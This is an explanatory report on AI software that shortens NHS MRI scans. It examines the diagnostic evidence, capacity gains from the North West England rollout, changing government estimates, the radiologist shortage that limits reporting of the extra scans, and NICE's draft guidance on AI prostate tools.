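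The gap is smaller when a hospital saves time only by taking fewer averages, because a lesion still shows up in the data, though with more noise. But software that works on finished images doesn't check its output against that data, so its safety depends on how strongly it smooths the image.

Regulation is a second safeguard. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software sold to produce or improve diagnostic images as a medical device. The manufacturer must show that the product is safe and works as intended, and an independent body reviews the evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices. Manufacturers do not have to run a trial that follows patients to a diagnosis, and they may rely partly on data from a similar product. Since June 2025, stricter rules in Great Britain have also required them to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents.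 This works well for faults that someone notices, but if software erases a tumour, the error may go unreported because the radiologist sees a normal image and the hospital has no full-length scan to compare it with.

That leaves much of the checking to hospitals. Ursprung and colleagues recommend that hospitals introduce the software in stages, at first running the fast series alongside the conventional one. They advise replacing the less important series before the two that a prostate diagnosis mainly depends on, and monitoring whether biopsies still find as much cancer. They also want the whole clinical team to review old and new images side by side.

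Comparisons of this kind catch poor settings and obvious faults, but they are usually too small to reveal rare errors. The North West programme tested its faster settings on healthy volunteers, whose scans can show whether an image is noisy or distorted but not whether it hides a tumour. Even if a hospital scanned 50 patients with tumours both ways and missed none on the fast images, it could only be confident that the true miss rate was below about 6%. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) instead uses a model observer, a program that stands in for a human reader. A program can look at far more images than a radiologist has time for, but Mai and colleagues found that none of their 263 brain studies used one.

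### Which uses have good evidence

The evidence is good for moderate acceleration of common examinations. For the brain, spine, shoulder and prostate, hospitals can probably scan a series in a half or a third of the usual time without making the images look worse, and the few studies that tested diagnosis at these speeds found small differences or none. The official claim is reasonable for a hospital that stays in this range and checks its settings. It is much less well supported for sixfold acceleration, very small lesions, rare diseases and breast cancer screening.

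Even the prostate studies did not confirm every patient's diagnosis. In the Groningen study, men with suspicious scans had biopsies, typically within six weeks. The study counted another 71 men as free of serious cancer because their original scans looked reassuring. Earlier research suggests that such scans are right 90–97% of the time, so between two and seven of these men may have had an undetected cancer. Van Lohuizen and colleagues did not follow them over the long term. The original scans also guided the biopsies, so the study would have counted a tumour visible only on an AI image as a false alarm. Ursprung and colleagues found no research on biopsies guided by AI images.

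A trial to settle the question would have to be large. Suppose radiologists find 93% of serious prostate cancers on full scans and 90% on fast ones, about the difference in Groningen between the full and sixfold T2-weighted series. If each man had only one type of scan, researchers would need about 1,350 men with cancer in each group to detect that difference reliably, or about 6,750 men in each group if one in five had the disease. A single hospital could not easily run such a trial, but the NHS sees enough patients to study the question from routine records. If every MRI report recorded whether the hospital had used AI reconstruction, as Ursprung and colleagues suggest, researchers could compare how many men later turned out to have cancer after a reassuring fast scan and after a reassuring conventional one.

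## How many more patients each upgraded scanner sees

A hospital that shortens its MRI scans also has to shorten its appointment slots if it wants to scan more people. Patients arrive at their appointment times, so if the slots stay at 30 minutes, the scanner is idle between the end of one scan and the next appointment.

The software speeds up only the scan, so the appointment slot shrinks by a smaller proportion than the scan does. Suppose a 30-minute slot contains 20 minutes of scanning and ten of preparation and changeover. If the software cuts the scanning time by a third, it saves 6 minutes 40 seconds, and the slot could fall to 23 minutes 20 seconds. The table applies this example to a 12-hour day.

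| | Average slot | Patients in 12 hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 30 min | 24 | – |
| Every slot shortened by the full time saved | 23 min 20 s | 30.9 | 29% |
| Every slot shortened to 25 minutes | 25 min | 28.8 | 20% |
| Seven in ten slots shortened to 25 minutes | 26 min 30 s | 27.2 | 13% |

The 29% gain is theoretical because booking offices do not schedule appointments 23 minutes and 20 seconds apart. Rounding the slots up to 25 minutes reduces the gain to 20%. Even with scanning time cut by a third, the gain falls to 13% if three in ten examinations keep their old slots, perhaps because the software does not cover them or staff have not yet changed the settings.

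Some departments choose not to shorten their slots. The Christie, a specialist cancer hospital in Manchester, made scans much faster on one machine but kept the old slot length so that it could fit in inpatients more easily. Patients still benefited from spending less time in the scanner. According to Jackson and Hutton, the physicists who reported on the North West programme, staff and patients said that faster scans reduced the need for sedation and let more patients with confusion finish the examination. This evidence is anecdotal, but a completed scan can save a slot because the hospital does not have to bring the patient back.

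In *Productivity plan*, a paper for NHS England's board, chief financial officer O'Mahony (2026) likewise wrote that technology in general raises productivity only if clinical practice changes along with it, and that the NHS had a poor record of turning potential gains into real ones.

### The first rollout in North West England

The most detailed evidence from working NHS scanners comes from that North West programme. According to RAD Magazine's *Novel MR acceleration methods*, NHS England began buying acceleration software for two regions in December 2021 as part of its Covid-19 recovery plan. It wanted each upgraded machine to scan at least 10% more patients. The North West received about £5.1 million for its 47 scanners, or roughly £109,000 each.

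Thirty of the scanners were at trusts that had a contract with the Christie's MRI physics group, and the group's results cover 27 of them, at 12 trusts. The group left out two scanners that did not have NHS radiographers and the Christie machine that kept its old slots.

Before changing anything, the physicists collected three figures for each type of examination: the average number of patients referred per month over the previous year, the length of the appointment slot, and the time the scanner spent collecting data. They gave priority to common examinations that the software was likely to speed up, and they checked how much of each slot the scan took up. The sessions with healthy volunteers came next, and radiologists or reporting radiographers compared the images. Once the faster settings were in use, each department decided how far to shorten its slots.

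The physicists then estimated the time this freed on each scanner. For one type of examination, the calculation was:

**extra slots per month = (old slot − new slot) × patients per month ÷ 30**

Dividing the minutes saved by 30 gives the number of extra half-hour appointments. For example, if a hospital scans 60 knees a month and shortens each slot from 30 minutes to 20, it saves 600 minutes, enough for 20 more appointments. The physicists added up the results for all the examinations they had sped up.

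The 18 scanners with AI software gained a total of 16,040 half-hour slots a year, or about 890 per scanner, which is 17 a week. For 15 of them, the group also had reliable patient numbers from before the upgrade, and the average estimated gain was 18.8%, nearly twice the target. The other three were in Blackpool, where the trust had been replacing scanners and sending many patients to outside providers, so its earlier figures did not represent a normal year.

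The nine scanners with only older methods gained little or nothing. One department that received compressed sensing had an estimated gain of 4.8%. Four of the six hospitals that relied on multi-slice imaging did not routinely scan joints, where it works best. At the Royal Bolton Hospital, physicists spent eight days working out of hours on new settings that made some scans faster, but the hospital could not shorten its slots, which were already among the shortest in the region. Jackson and Hutton admit that the NHS chose some of this software in a hurry and with limited information, and that in hindsight those decisions "did not represent value for money".

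The nine scanners also provide a rough comparison group. The same physicists applied the same method at the hospitals with older techniques and freed hardly any time. This suggests that much of the 18.8% came from the AI software, and not just from reviewing appointments, which may uncover overlong slots that a hospital can shorten without new software. The comparison is not a fair test, though, because several of those hospitals scanned mainly inpatients or cancer patients, whose appointments are harder to shorten.

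### How reliable the 18.8% is

The figure of 16,040 is an estimate of freed time, not a count of extra patients. It assumes that each hospital's mix of referrals stays the same. The freed time leads to more scans only if the department fills the new slots, which it may not do if patients miss appointments or a radiographer is off sick.

Jackson and Hutton checked the estimate against booking records for two scanners at one Manchester trust, averaged over five months:

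| Site | Estimated extra slots a month | Extra patients a month in the records |
|---|---|---|
| North Manchester General Hospital | 53 | 59 |
| Withington community diagnostic centre | 82.5 | 126 |

Both scanners handled more extra patients than the method predicted. Withington treats only outpatients, and many come for knee, ankle or lower-back scans in slots of less than half an hour, so 30 freed minutes can fit more than one patient. If 126 patients shared the time of 82.5 half-hour slots, each had just under 20 minutes, which is plausible for these scans.

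The check supports the method, but two scanners are a small sample. The physicists chose these two because their services had been stable enough for a comparison, and a stable service may be better than most at filling new slots.

Counting patients before and after each upgrade might seem simpler and more convincing. Jackson and Hutton advise against it because too many other things changed at the same time:

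- Scanners were out of use for long periods during upgrades and breakdowns.
- Hospitals sent more or fewer patients to private companies, which left their own scanners with easier or harder cases.
- Some hospitals started services that need long appointments, such as scans for people with pacemakers.
- Early in the pandemic, departments had added cleaning time to every slot, and they later removed it.
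- Departments with several scanners moved work between them.

The number of patients seen on an upgraded scanner can be very misleading. Suppose a hospital upgrades one of its two scanners, and staff send the quick knee scans to that machine and the slow heart scans to the other. The upgraded scanner's patient numbers rise steeply, even if the hospital as a whole sees hardly any more patients.

The end of pandemic cleaning could also have inflated the group's own estimate. If a slot recorded before the upgrade included five minutes for cleaning, the calculation would count those minutes as time saved by the software. Jackson and Hutton do not say whether they corrected for this. But their total also leaves out gains on other scanners. Three of the trusts had already copied the faster settings to other machines and shortened the slots there too.

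Jackson and Hutton were evaluating their own group's work, and they call the AI software a "gamechanger". However, they have no obvious commercial motive. They are the contacts for a working group on acceleration at the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine (IPEM), a professional body. The working group's members receive no money from scanner manufacturers, according to IPEM's *MR Advanced Acceleration Technology Task and Finish Group*. The group was set up because there was no standard way to introduce the software. IPEM includes Jackson and Hutton's account in its *MR Advanced Acceleration Technology Case Studies*, with a warning that settings may be specific to one centre.

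A trust without a specialist physics team may gain less. The Christie physicists sent at least two people to each volunteer session and spent a significant but unrecorded amount of time on preparation and analysis.

### Whether the upgrade pays for itself

NHS England told the group that an MRI scan from a private company cost £116.80 on average. At that price, 16,040 scans a year would cost £1.87 million, so the £2.74 million spent on the 18 AI scanners would pay for itself in under 18 months. The licences alone would pay for themselves in about 11 months.

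A trust makes these savings only if it would otherwise have paid a company to do the scans. If it uses the new slots for patients who would otherwise have waited longer, those patients benefit from an earlier scan, but the trust's costs rise because it has to pay for a radiologist's time and any contrast medium. The calculation also leaves out the money spent on the nine scanners that gained little, and the physicists' time, which the trusts' existing contracts covered. Volunteer sessions took up a small amount of scanner time, which shorter slots made up for within three months.

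Jackson and Hutton calculate that, without the upgrades, the North West would have needed three more scanners to gain the same capacity, at a cost of at least £2.4 million for the machines alone. They compare this with the £1.67 million cost of the licences. With hardware included, the upgrades cost slightly more than three new machines, but most of the hardware money went on renewing two worn-out scanners, which should now last many more years. A new scanner also needs a room, a maintenance contract and its own radiographers, while an upgraded one can scan more patients in the same hours with the same team.

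### Results from other hospitals

Several other services have published results, often with larger gains. NHS Humber Health Partnership, which runs hospitals in Hull, Grimsby and Scunthorpe, can now see 31 patients in 12 hours of routine lower-back scans, 48% more than the 21 it saw before. A routine head scan now takes 20 minutes instead of 30, and a prostate scan takes 30 instead of 45.

But a full day of lower-back scans is close to a best case, because radiographers use the same equipment and settings for everyone and no patient with a complicated condition delays the others. The partnership does not give a figure for all its patients.

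NHS Fife, in Scotland, introduced Siemens' Deep Resolve at two hospitals. The average examination fell from about 30 minutes to under 24, and staff completed almost 1,900 extra appointments in six months, according to DI Europe's *NHS Fife Cuts MRI Scan Times Over 20% With Siemens AI*. If appointment slots shortened by the same amount, each scanner could scan at least 25% more patients. The health board also stopped hiring mobile scanners, so some of the extra appointments probably replaced scans on those machines. The article is a trade report that includes praise from the supplier, and it does not compare Fife with a similar service that had no upgrade.

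At a community diagnostic centre in Fitzrovia, central London, most patients' appointments have fallen from 45 minutes to 30. InHealth, the company that introduced the software there, gives these figures in RAD Magazine's *Software upgrade means speedier MRI scans at central London medical hub*. In principle, the centre can now see 50% more of those patients in the same time. However, its original appointments were 50% longer than the 30 minutes in the NHS's planning figures, so InHealth had more time to cut.

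The private hospital group Spire Healthcare (2026) reports that its scanners at 21 hospitals went from an average of 1.9 scans an hour to 2.3, a gain of 21%. Some orthopaedic scans, such as those of the knee, fell from about 30 minutes to 15. Not every examination shortened that much, and the average time per patient, including preparation and changeover, fell only from about 32 minutes to 26.

| Service | What the figure covers | Gain in patients |
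|---|---|---|
| Fitzrovia | Most appointments at one centre | 50%, in principle |
| Hull | A day of routine lower-back scans | 48% |
| NHS Fife | Average examination at two hospitals | 25%, in principle |
| Spire | Hourly average at 21 private hospitals | 21% |
| North West England | 15 NHS scanners with AI software | 18.8% (estimated) |

Gains tend to be smaller where the figures cover more of a scanner's work. Hospitals and suppliers also have little reason to advertise an upgrade that made no difference, whereas Jackson and Hutton included their failures. A national average of 40% or 50% is therefore very unlikely, and one between 10% and 20% fits the evidence much better.

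### How the official estimates have changed

The previous government made the national promises in its Spring Budget of March 2024. The Budget included money to upgrade more than 100 MRI scanners with AI, as part of a £2 billion programme for NHS computer systems, according to the Health Innovation Network's *Spring 2024 Budget*. According to the Budget, the upgraded scanners would deliver faster results for 130,000 patients a year and "help doctors read results more quickly and accurately", as quoted in Digital Health's *Spring Budget includes £3.4billion extra investment in NHS digitisation* (2024). The quoted words describe AI that reads images, not software that speeds up the scan. The next day Victoria Atkins, then health secretary, said in *The 2024 Budget and NHS productivity* (2024) that more than 130,000 patients a year would get their results faster.

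Two months later, in a written answer to an MP, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Magnetic Resonance Imagers* (2024), the health minister Andrew Stephenson instead used the same figure, 130,000, for the number of additional patients who would have a scan. The number who would have a faster scan should be much higher, because 100 scanners that each see 24 patients a day examine about 840,000 people a year. The MP had asked how much sooner patients would get their results, but Stephenson replied that the department could not estimate this because it had no data on how long results took.

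The answer set out the calculation behind the 130,000. The NHS expected to scan 3.71 more patients a day on each upgraded scanner, a 15.5% gain on the average of 24. That came to 26 more a week and 1,300 more a year, or 130,000 a year for 100 scanners. The figures hold only if each scanner runs 12 hours a day, seven days a week, 50 weeks a year. At the same hourly rate, a scanner running ten hours a day from Monday to Friday would add only about 770 patients a year.

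The 3.71 figure remained unexplained. When an MP asked the government to publish the modelling, the reply, also published as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Magnetic Resonance Imagers*, repeated the same table. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Workforce requirements for AI-enabled MRI scanners* assumed the estimate was correct and calculated how many more radiologists would be needed.

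In July 2025, the present government's health minister Baroness Merron told the UK Parliament that early evidence suggested the software might cut scan times by 30% to 35%. She said that this, together with "best practice booking and scheduling", could produce an overall gain of 20%, or about 120,000 more tests a year. A hospital that cut its scanning time by a third and shortened every 30-minute slot to 25 minutes would also gain 20%.

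In the National Cancer Plan of February 2026, the government hoped that AI acceleration would add capacity for 154,000 more scans "to March 2029", according to HTN's *National Cancer Plan launches with focus on tech, data, AI, diagnostics, robotics* (2026). This may be a yearly figure or a total for the whole period. If it is a total over three years, it comes to only about 51,000 a year.

In November 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care put the average gain at 14% and the extra scans from a full rollout at up to 162,000 a year.

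| Date | Gain per scanner | Extra scans | Number of scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 15.5% | 130,000 a year | 100 |
| July 2025 | 20% | About 120,000 a year | Not clear |
| February 2026 | Not given | 154,000 "to March 2029" | Not given |
| November 2026 | 14% | Up to 162,000 a year | Not given |

The department does not say where the 14% or the 162,000 comes from, and no published evaluation appears to support either. The announcement's wording suggests that the 14% was measured, but it could equally be a planning assumption, like the 15.5% of 2024. If officials measured it by comparing patient numbers before and after each upgrade, it would have the problems that led Jackson and Hutton to reject that method.

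The 14% figure is at least believable. A hospital that shortened three-quarters of its 30-minute slots to 25 minutes would fit in 14% more patients. So the figure may have dropped from 20% in 2025 only because it now describes a typical department rather than a well-organised one.

### A count that did not move

Merron told Parliament that 216 scanners in 80 trusts had the software, the same numbers Stephenson had given 14 months earlier. Either the rollout had stopped or the department was reusing an old count.

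A pause is quite plausible. The law firm Mills & Reeve pointed out at the time, in *NHS digitisation to get an extra £3.4bn*, that the Budget money would not arrive until 2025–26, after a general election. The present government then had to decide its own spending plans. But the count may also have been incomplete, because any new scanners that trusts bought with the software during those 14 months should have raised it.

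Merron's figures are also inconsistent. If 216 scanners produce 120,000 extra tests a year, each produces about 556 extra, less than half of the 1,300 in the 2024 estimate. If 556 is a 20% gain, each scanner previously did about 2,800 scans a year, or eight a day, compared with an average of roughly 7,500 a year in England. An extra 120,000 scans would be a 20% gain for about 80 average scanners, so perhaps the estimate covers only some of the upgraded machines, or a future batch.

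In September 2025 Smyth told the UK Parliament that NHS England had added acceleration software to its national specifications for replacement MRI scanners. If trusts replaced a tenth of their MRI scanners each year, more than 60 a year could arrive with the software. The share of scanners that have it would then rise gradually, even if no trust accepted the offer of an upgrade.

### Testing the figure of 162,000

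Comparing the 162,000 extra scans a year with the North West results requires an assumption about how many scanners will produce them. If the count of 216 is still right, and those machines are the 54% of compatible scanners that already have the software, there would be 400 compatible scanners in all and 184 still to upgrade. If those 184 produced all of the extra scans, each would do about 880 more a year, compared with the Christie group's estimate of about 890.

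The total of 400 compatible scanners is also plausible. England had 656 MRI scanners in March 2025, according to a written answer to the UK Parliament, so 400 would be about 61% of them. In the North West, 18 of the 27 scanners in the study (67%) received AI software.

Still, the close match between 880 and 890 may be a coincidence. The count of 216 was already old in July 2025, and trusts have probably upgraded more scanners since. The department's wording also leaves open whether the 162,000 comes only from future upgrades or includes the scans that upgraded machines already provide. The result changes a great deal with these assumptions:

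| Assumption | Scanners sharing the 162,000 | Extra scans each per year |
|---|---|---|
| 216 upgraded so far; future upgrades only | 184 | 880 |
| 300 upgraded so far; future upgrades only | 256 | 630 |
| 216 upgraded so far; all compatible scanners | 400 | 405 |

Each of these figures is below the 1,300 that the NHS expected in 2024, so the department seems to have become more cautious about what one upgrade can do, or to have stopped assuming that every scanner runs 12 hours a day, seven days a week.

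If 880 extra scans are a 14% gain, each scanner did about 6,300 scans a year before its upgrade. That is between the national average of 7,500 and the little over 5,000 left if private companies do 30% of the scans. So the department's two figures are compatible if 184 scanners share the gain. If all 400 shared it, each scanner would have done only about 2,900 scans a year before its upgrade, which is much too low.

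On the more favourable reading, the remaining upgrades would be good value. They would allow an extra 162,000 scans a year, about as many as 22 average MRI scanners perform. Buying 22 scanners would cost £22 million before installation, at the price officials used in 2024, and the NHS would also need rooms and staff for them. Licences for 184 scanners would cost about £17 million at the North West price, plus the cost of any new hardware the machines needed.

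The timing of the upgrades also limits how much the software could have contributed to the extra million scans at community diagnostic centres since the year to March 2024. By mid-May 2024, 216 scanners had the software, so most of them were probably using it during that year or shortly afterwards. They could add to later growth only if they had been upgraded late in the year or if hospitals took time to shorten their slots. If trusts had upgraded another 84 scanners by the time of the announcement, bringing the total to 300, those 84 would provide about 75,000 more scans in a full year at the Christie rate, some of them in hospitals rather than the centres.

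## Who reads the extra scans

The AI software shortens MRI scans, but not the time radiologists spend reading them. The Royal College of Radiologists, their professional body, raised this objection soon after the previous government promised the upgrades. Its president at the time, Katharine Halliday, said the root problem lay "not in the availability of scanners" but in the shortage of people to interpret the scans.

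### The College's arithmetic

In 2024 the Royal College of Radiologists worked out how many more consultants the NHS would need to report the 130,000 extra scans a year that officials then expected. It assumed that an MRI report takes 15 minutes on average. It also assumed that a consultant works 40 hours a week for 40 weeks a year and spends half of that time reporting, which comes to 800 hours. The calculation is then:

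**consultants needed = extra scans × 15 minutes ÷ 60 ÷ 800 hours**

The College's own result is in the first row of the table. The other rows apply the same method to later figures.

| Extra scans a year | Reporting hours | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 (the 2024 estimate for 100 upgraded scanners) | 32,500 | 40.6 |
| 162,000 (the 2026 estimate for a full rollout) | 40,500 | 51 |
| 1 million (growth at community diagnostic centres over two years) | 250,000 | 312 |
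| 1.68 million (growth in all NHS CT and MRI over two years) | 420,000 | 525 |

The last two rows are rough guides, because they include CT scans and the College's 15-minute figure is for MRI. The row for the whole NHS is the better measure of the extra reading, since hospitals would otherwise have done some of the million scans at the centres.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every radiology department in the UK completed, strongly supports the assumption about working time. It found that consultants spend 48% of their time reporting. But for 17% of their time they report with a resident doctor (a doctor in training) beside them, which is probably slower. If consultants produced no reports during that time, reporting the 162,000 scans would take about 82 of them instead of 51.

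The results are also numbers of full-time posts, and 41% of consultants work less than full time, typically about 31 hours a week. So the NHS would need about 55 people to fill 51 full-time posts.

The 15-minute figure is harder to check, and the College does not give its source. Hospitals have gained most from the software on common examinations such as knees and lower backs, which may take less time to read than the average MRI scan. At ten minutes each, reporting the 162,000 scans would take 34 consultants.

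The census offers some direct evidence that faster scanning creates more work. About 41% of departments said they used AI to help acquire images, a category that includes MRI acceleration. Around a third of those said it had increased their workload, roughly twice as many as reported a decrease, and about half had noticed no change. These figures are the impressions of the radiologists who run the departments, not measurements. Some of the extra work falls on radiographers.

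### How many radiologists are missing

The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK had 32% fewer consultant radiologists in 2025 than it needed, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts. The gap in England was 33%, or about 2,000 doctors, according to regional figures in the College's *The state of the diagnostic imaging and cancer workforce in England*. The College expects the gap to reach 41% by 2030.

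The 51 consultants needed for a full rollout of the AI software would add only about 2.5% to England's existing shortage. The objection to the software is therefore an objection to adding any scans before the NHS has enough people to read them.

The size of the gap depends on how many radiologists the College thinks safe care requires, and the College represents radiologists. It has also changed its method over the years, so it warns against close comparison with earlier figures. Comparison with the European Union also suggests a shortage, but a smaller one. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, including those in training, and the EU has 12.7. Matching the EU would take 23% more radiologists, whereas closing the College's 32% gap would take 47% more.

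The number of scans has also grown faster than the number of people who read them. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of complex scans, mainly CT and MRI, rose by an average of 5.9% a year, while the number of consultants rose by 3.9%. At those rates, there are about 10% more complex scans per consultant than five years earlier. The gap was wider in the latest year the College compared, when complex scans in England rose by 9% and consultants by 4.2%.

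NHS England's more recent figures are less alarming. CT and MRI scans rose by 4.5% in the year to March 2026, so the workload per consultant hardly changed if recruitment continued at the same pace. But the whole UK gained only 182 full-time-equivalent consultants in 2025. Two such years would add 364, well short of the 525 needed for England's extra CT and MRI scans by the College's method.

The shortage of radiologists is worst in places that already struggle to recruit. It ranges from 22% in London to 43% in the North East, and is much worse in small acute hospitals than in teaching hospitals. One department head told the College that their department had doubled its scanning capacity over five years but had a net loss of three radiologists, which made catching up "almost impossible".

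### Late reports and bought-in reading

NHS England's August 2023 guidance gives hospitals four weeks from the scan to produce a report. AuntMinnieEurope reported that nearly one million results took more than a month in 2025. That is about 2% of the total if the figure covers all imaging, including X-rays, or about 7% if it covers only CT and MRI.

Most patients get their report well within four weeks. The median for MRI is three days, even though the service is missing a third of its consultants, partly because the NHS pays for a lot of extra reading. Department heads estimate that their staff report 62% of CT scans and 66% of MRI scans within their contracted hours. Private companies, whose radiologists read the scans remotely, report 28% of CT scans and 24% of MRI scans. NHS staff read most of the rest as paid overtime.

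This extra reading cost the UK £362 million in 2025, about twice as much as in 2021. England spent £315 million in the financial year 2024–25, of which £210 million went to private companies. The Royal College of Radiologists calculates that £315 million would pay the salaries of 2,633 consultants, which is more than England's shortfall.

Outsourcing all 162,000 extra MRI scans at £58 each would cost £9.4 million a year, while the salaries of 51 consultants would come to about £6 million. This comparison makes employing consultants look cheaper than it is, because hospitals would also have to pay for pensions, national insurance and equipment. The outsourcing price is also probably lower than £58. If companies reported the same shares of scans in England as in the UK as a whole, they read about 3.6 million CT and MRI scans there, which comes to £58 each if the £210 million covered only those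 scans, but it may also cover X-rays.

The stronger argument for employing consultants is that they spend the other half of their week on work an outside company does not do, such as advising other doctors, attending cancer team meetings and training new radiologists. Outsourcing also creates work for the hospital, including checking outside reports. Nine in ten department heads were concerned about this extra workload, and 86% were concerned about quality.

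Money alone could not fill the posts quickly, because there are too few trained radiologists for the NHS to hire. About three in ten NHS consultants already do some work for the reporting companies, so a hospital may be paying a company for evening work by a radiologist whom the NHS employs during the day.

Despite this spending, about four-fifths of department heads told the College they knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by a shortage of radiologists.

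### Evening scans

Imperial College Healthcare, an NHS trust in London, tested evening MRI scans with Philips between January and July 2025. It ran scanners for 12 to 16 hours a day, five days a week, and saw 1,356 more patients in six months, according to The Independent's *MRI scans late at night could help ‘cut NHS waiting list’*. That is about ten extra patients each weekday.

Only 1.1% of patients missed their appointments, compared with the usual 5–7%. On a scanner with 24 slots a day, a fall from 6% to 1.1% would allow about one more scan a day. Nine in ten patients had their scan within three weeks of referral.

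Experienced radiographers supported the evening teams remotely. They could watch live feeds from several scanners and talk less experienced colleagues through an examination, so the trust did not need a senior radiographer beside every machine. The trust also said the system had roughly doubled the number of staff it could train.

The trust kept complex cases for the daytime, so the evening patients had simpler examinations. A hospital that scanned its full mix of patients in the evening would probably see fewer patients. Philips also has a commercial interest in the result because the remote support uses its technology.

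The pilot addressed a shortage of radiographers, who are as necessary to the new scanners as radiologists. Mark Leftwich, managing director of Philips in the UK and Ireland, said England had a growing shortage of radiographers but gave no figure. The College's census covers doctors, so it doesn't measure how many scanners sit idle because no one is available to operate them.

By the College's method, Imperial's 1,356 extra scans would take 339 hours to report, so a year of evening scanning would occupy about 85% of one consultant's reporting time. Stephen Harden, the College's current president, welcomed the idea of scans after 8pm but said more scans would need more doctors to interpret them. In his comment on the November 2026 announcement, Harden was much less critical than Halliday had been in 2024. He asked for enough staff as well as equipment, but told the Department of Health and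 Social Care that the College was "pleased" with the rollout.

### Ways to get more scans read

The College's main proposal is to train more radiologists. Eleven doctors applied for each first-year place in 2025, up from about four in 2013. But in England a trust must pay half the yearly cost of a training post, so some trusts turn down places they are offered. National bodies in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland pay the full cost.

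The College has published two different estimates of what 10% more training places would achieve over ten years. In its UK census report, it estimates that they would save £100 million and halve the shortfall, while in its briefing for England it estimates a saving of £90 million and a 90% cut in the shortfall. Differences between the four nations might explain part of this, but England has most of the UK's radiologists, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile.

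Training takes 5.8 years on average, so a doctor who starts in 2027 will probably not become a consultant until about 2033, four years after the deadline for offering every trust the MRI upgrade.

Hospitals could hire some radiologists sooner by ending recruitment freezes. In 2025, 38% of UK radiology departments reported a freeze on some or all posts, twice as many as the year before. One radiologist who passed the final exams in March 2025 could not get a job until December, because hospitals kept cancelling posts for lack of money. The Royal College of Radiologists has written to Karin Smyth, the health minister, to ask for urgent action, according to its *RCR calls for urgent government intervention on recruitment freezes*.

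Radiographers with extra training can also report some images. Consultants still report nearly all CT and MRI scans, so reporting radiographers would help mainly by taking on X-rays, which would leave consultants more time for CT and MRI. In the census, 70% of departments that had shared work differently between professions, or hired more administrative staff, said productivity had risen, a higher share than for any other measure. However, radiographers can't operate scanners while they are writing reports, and the NHS needs more people for both jobs.

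The government's answer relies more on technology and organisation. When asked in late 2025 how the government would get scans reported within four weeks, Smyth told the UK Parliament about investment in digital systems, home working, approved overtime schemes and 22 imaging networks, but did not mention hiring or training more radiologists.

An imaging network is a group of trusts that can share scans, so a radiologist in one hospital can report for another. This helps when a department has a sudden backlog or lacks a specialist. The College also wants hospitals to use networks more to reduce outsourcing. But a network cannot create spare capacity, and every region of England is short of radiologists.

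Doctors could also order fewer scans. The College believes that many scans don't benefit patients, and wants every trust to have software that helps doctors choose the right test. The 162,000 extra MRI scans equal about 1.1% of the CT and MRI scans the NHS carries out, so if doctors avoided about one scan in 90, radiologists would have roughly enough time to read the extra ones.

Radiologists also lose time to administration. The College wants the government to invest in AI for this work, including drafting reports. In the Autumn Budget of October 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin" (Pye, 2026, *Budget 2026*). Only 11% of radiology departments use AI to draft reports. About a quarter of those said it had reduced their workload, a slightly higher share than for any other use of AI in the census.

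### NICE's draft guidance on prostate tools

Prostate MRI is a natural place to try AI that interprets images because the scans take a long time to read and accuracy varies with the radiologist's experience. A mistake can lead to an unnecessary biopsy or a late diagnosis.

In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), NICE assessed the seven prostate tools for what it calls early use. This is a quick assessment for products that could meet a national need but have little NHS use or supporting evidence, and they must already have regulatory approval.

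The draft guidance of October 2026 proposed a two-year trial period for five of the tools: AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID, Prostate Intelligence (Pi) and QP-Prostate. NICE wants more research on the other two, hProstate and mdProstate, before the NHS uses them routinely.

According to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* (2026), the evidence has to cover:

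- how accurate the tools are in ordinary hospitals
- how many biopsies patients have
- how long they wait for a biopsy and a diagnosis
- how the tools affect radiologists' capacity and working methods
- what happens to the patients afterwards.

The NHS would have much to find out about products it was already using. A radiologist would still review every scan along with the AI's findings, which limits the risk but also the time a hospital can save.

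NICE's committee thought the tools could make readings more accurate and consistent, especially in hospitals without a prostate specialist. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025) tested one of the five, Pi, on scans from UK hospitals that had not supplied its training data. The researchers compared Pi's results with the original readings by radiologists, who had the support of a wider clinical team. This kind of study can measure how well the software finds cancer on its own, but not whether it makes radiologists faster or more accurate.

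Accuracy also varies between products and groups of patients. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports that one AI model had an AUC of 0.89 (1 would be perfect) on scans not used to develop it. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.81 for prostate software tested on 600 patients. The software did significantly worse for men on active surveillance, who have regular checks instead of immediate treatment. A hospital could therefore get good results for newly referred patients but poor ones in its follow-up clinic.

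Reactions to the draft were mostly favourable. Amy Rylance of the charity Prostate Cancer UK said AI could be a "game changer" and that men could get a faster and more accurate diagnosis, according to Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026). She went further than NICE, which has asked for evidence on both speed and accuracy. Prabhakar Rajan, the urology professor who called the evidence limited, told the Science Media Centre that researchers also need to show whether the tools reduce unnecessary biopsies and work equally well for different groups of patients. Rajan declared that he had founded a company, healthXY, and had received payments from several drug and device makers.

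NICE originally planned to publish the draft in August and the final guidance on 12 November 2026. The draft came out more than two months late, and Healthcare Today still described the guidance as a draft on 2 December.

### Whether AI saves radiologists time

AI's effect on reading time matters more to the shortage of radiologists than its accuracy does, and the evidence on this effect is discouraging. In the Royal College of Radiologists' census, 58% of departments used AI to help interpret images. Of these, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and nearly three-quarters had noticed no effect. The College points out that some tools were new and their benefits may not have appeared yet.

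One radiologist said that AI could slow down the reporting of stroke scans, because the radiologist had to check its findings, often decided that they were wrong, and then had to explain this in the report. Another said that AI for prostate MRI "probably helps", but that getting it into use had been slow and convoluted.

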